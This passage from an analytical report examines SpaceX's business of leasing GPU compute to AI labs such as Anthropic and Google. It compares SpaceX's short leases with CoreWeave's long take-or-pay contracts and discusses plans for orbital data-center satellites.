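| OpenAI | No sales assumed | Musk, in November |

Reflection AI may be paying about $150 million a month. Heffernan (2026), in *SpaceX Is an AI Company Now*, put the rent from three tenants at $2.32 billion a month in August but didn't make clear who the third was. Anthropic's June fee and Google's full fee add up to $2.17 billion, which leaves $150 million for the third tenant. That would rent about 18,000 GPUs at Google's price. This estimate needs confirming, because Heffernan writes for an investor site and doesn't explain where the total comes from.

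Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the Pentagon talks concerned data-center capacity for running AI models and that a deal could be worth billions of dollars. The US government already buys launches and satellites from SpaceX. It would be a steadier tenant than an AI company, and it doesn't compete with Grok.

The Information's *How SpaceX's AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* treats the talks with Microsoft as a sign of how fully Musk has embraced the AI cloud business after initial reluctance. No deal with Microsoft had become public by early December.

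OpenAI would be an obvious customer if it and SpaceX got on better. Musk co-founded OpenAI, left, and later sued it. On November 18 he said SpaceX's outlook includes no future sales to OpenAI, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Outlook Assumes No Future Compute Sales to OpenAI, Musk Says* (2026), and he questioned whether OpenAI's need for compute would keep growing if its products ran into trouble. The forecast doesn't rule out a deal, since Musk rented Anthropic a data center a few months after publicly attacking it.

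Kitson puts Google's payments at about $800 million a month, not the $920 million in its contract. The figure may just be imprecise, but under the contract's late-delivery clause, $800 million would correspond to about 96,000 GPUs. That is a small reason to doubt that Google got all 110,000 of its GPUs on time.

Meta, another AI developer, was in talks in July to lease compute to Anthropic for up to $10 billion over two years, or about $417 million a month, Quiroz-Gutierrez noted. If several labs start renting out spare machines, that will push prices down, and leasing will be weaker evidence that a company has given up on its own models.

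### How SpaceX compares with CoreWeave

The neocloud CoreWeave shows what a committed landlord looks like.

| | SpaceX | CoreWeave |
|---|---|---|
| Sales that customers can't cancel | At least $16 billion of rent from December 2026 | $132.3 billion at the end of September 2026 |
| Length of commitment | 90 days' notice after a short fixed period | Typically two to five years |
| Largest tenant | Anthropic, at least three-quarters of the rent in the third quarter | Microsoft, 62% of revenue in 2024 |
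| Interest on a recent bond sale | 5.855% on average, June 2026 | 9.25%, May 2025 |
| Other income | Starlink, launches, Grok, X and Cursor | Very little |

SpaceX's $16 billion is what Anthropic and Google owe for December through March, assuming Google can't give notice before January. Including SpaceX's unnamed customers could raise the total to about $21 billion. CoreWeave's figure is still more than six times as large.

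CoreWeave's customers mostly sign take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for the full term whether or not they use the machines. CoreWeave borrows against those payments, often using the GPUs as security. It had about $8 billion of debt at the end of 2024, according to its 2025 prospectus, and has borrowed much more since. It needs long contracts because without them nobody would lend to it at a reasonable interest rate.

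SpaceX can offer short leases because it doesn't need the income from them to borrow. Lenders can rely on Starlink's profits and the cash from the share sale for repayment. At the end of June, SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities, about four times the value of the bonds it had just sold. It has since spent a lot of that money.

The short leases have paid well so far. SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, said in August that the terms had improved with each agreement and that new spending on compute was paying for itself in less than a year. CoreWeave can't raise the rent on machines it has already leased until 2029. SpaceX is therefore the better-placed landlord in a shortage, but in a glut it would lose its tenants within months, while CoreWeave's would have to keep paying for as long as they could afford to.

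SpaceX's leases look more like an option on high prices than CoreWeave's business does. That fits the mixed view reasonably well, since a company that intended to be a landlord permanently would probably lock in today's prices. It also fits the view that Musk simply expects rents to keep rising. He told analysts that demand for memory was growing about ten times as fast as supply, and that prices should rise as a result.

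### Data centers in orbit

SpaceX plans to put computers into orbit on satellites called Starmind. Each satellite would carry a version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, which links 72 GPUs. The prospectus gave 2028 as the earliest date for launching computing satellites, but in August Musk said SpaceX expected to start in 2027. He also wants to use the same simplified design on the ground, because he thinks it will cost less than a standard rack.

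One rack per satellite is a good size for inference, because a large model fits on 72 GPUs and a satellite can process a user's request mostly on its own. Training is much harder to spread across satellites, because the GPUs would have to exchange results over laser links between moving spacecraft. Orbital computing would therefore mostly be used to run trained models for some years, whether Grok or a tenant's.

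Matching Google's 110,000 GPUs would take about 1,500 of these satellites, around a sixth as many as Starlink's broadband network has. A current rack weighs about 1.4 tons, and in orbit it would also need solar panels and radiators to shed heat. If each satellite weighed three tons, together they would weigh about 4,600 tons, nearly twice what SpaceX's Falcon rockets carry to orbit in a year. The plan therefore depends on Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, which had not yet reached orbit when Musk described the satellites.

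On the landlord view, the satellites are more computing capacity to rent out, and two possible customers have shown interest. Anthropic has said it would like to develop orbital computing with SpaceX, and Google has discussed launching test hardware for its own project. SpaceX owns the rockets, which would give it an advantage that CoreWeave couldn't copy.

The view that xAI is still a frontier lab depends on the satellites doing something for Grok that data centers in Memphis can't. The extra electricity SpaceX expects to get in orbit would speed up Grok's training only if training in orbit worked, or if moving inference into space freed enough capacity on the ground.

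The mixed view requires the least from the technology. Rent from Memphis would help pay for the first satellites, and SpaceX could decide later who gets to use them. But SpaceX would have to keep its tenants for several years, and the contracts commit Google and Anthropic only until the spring of 2027.
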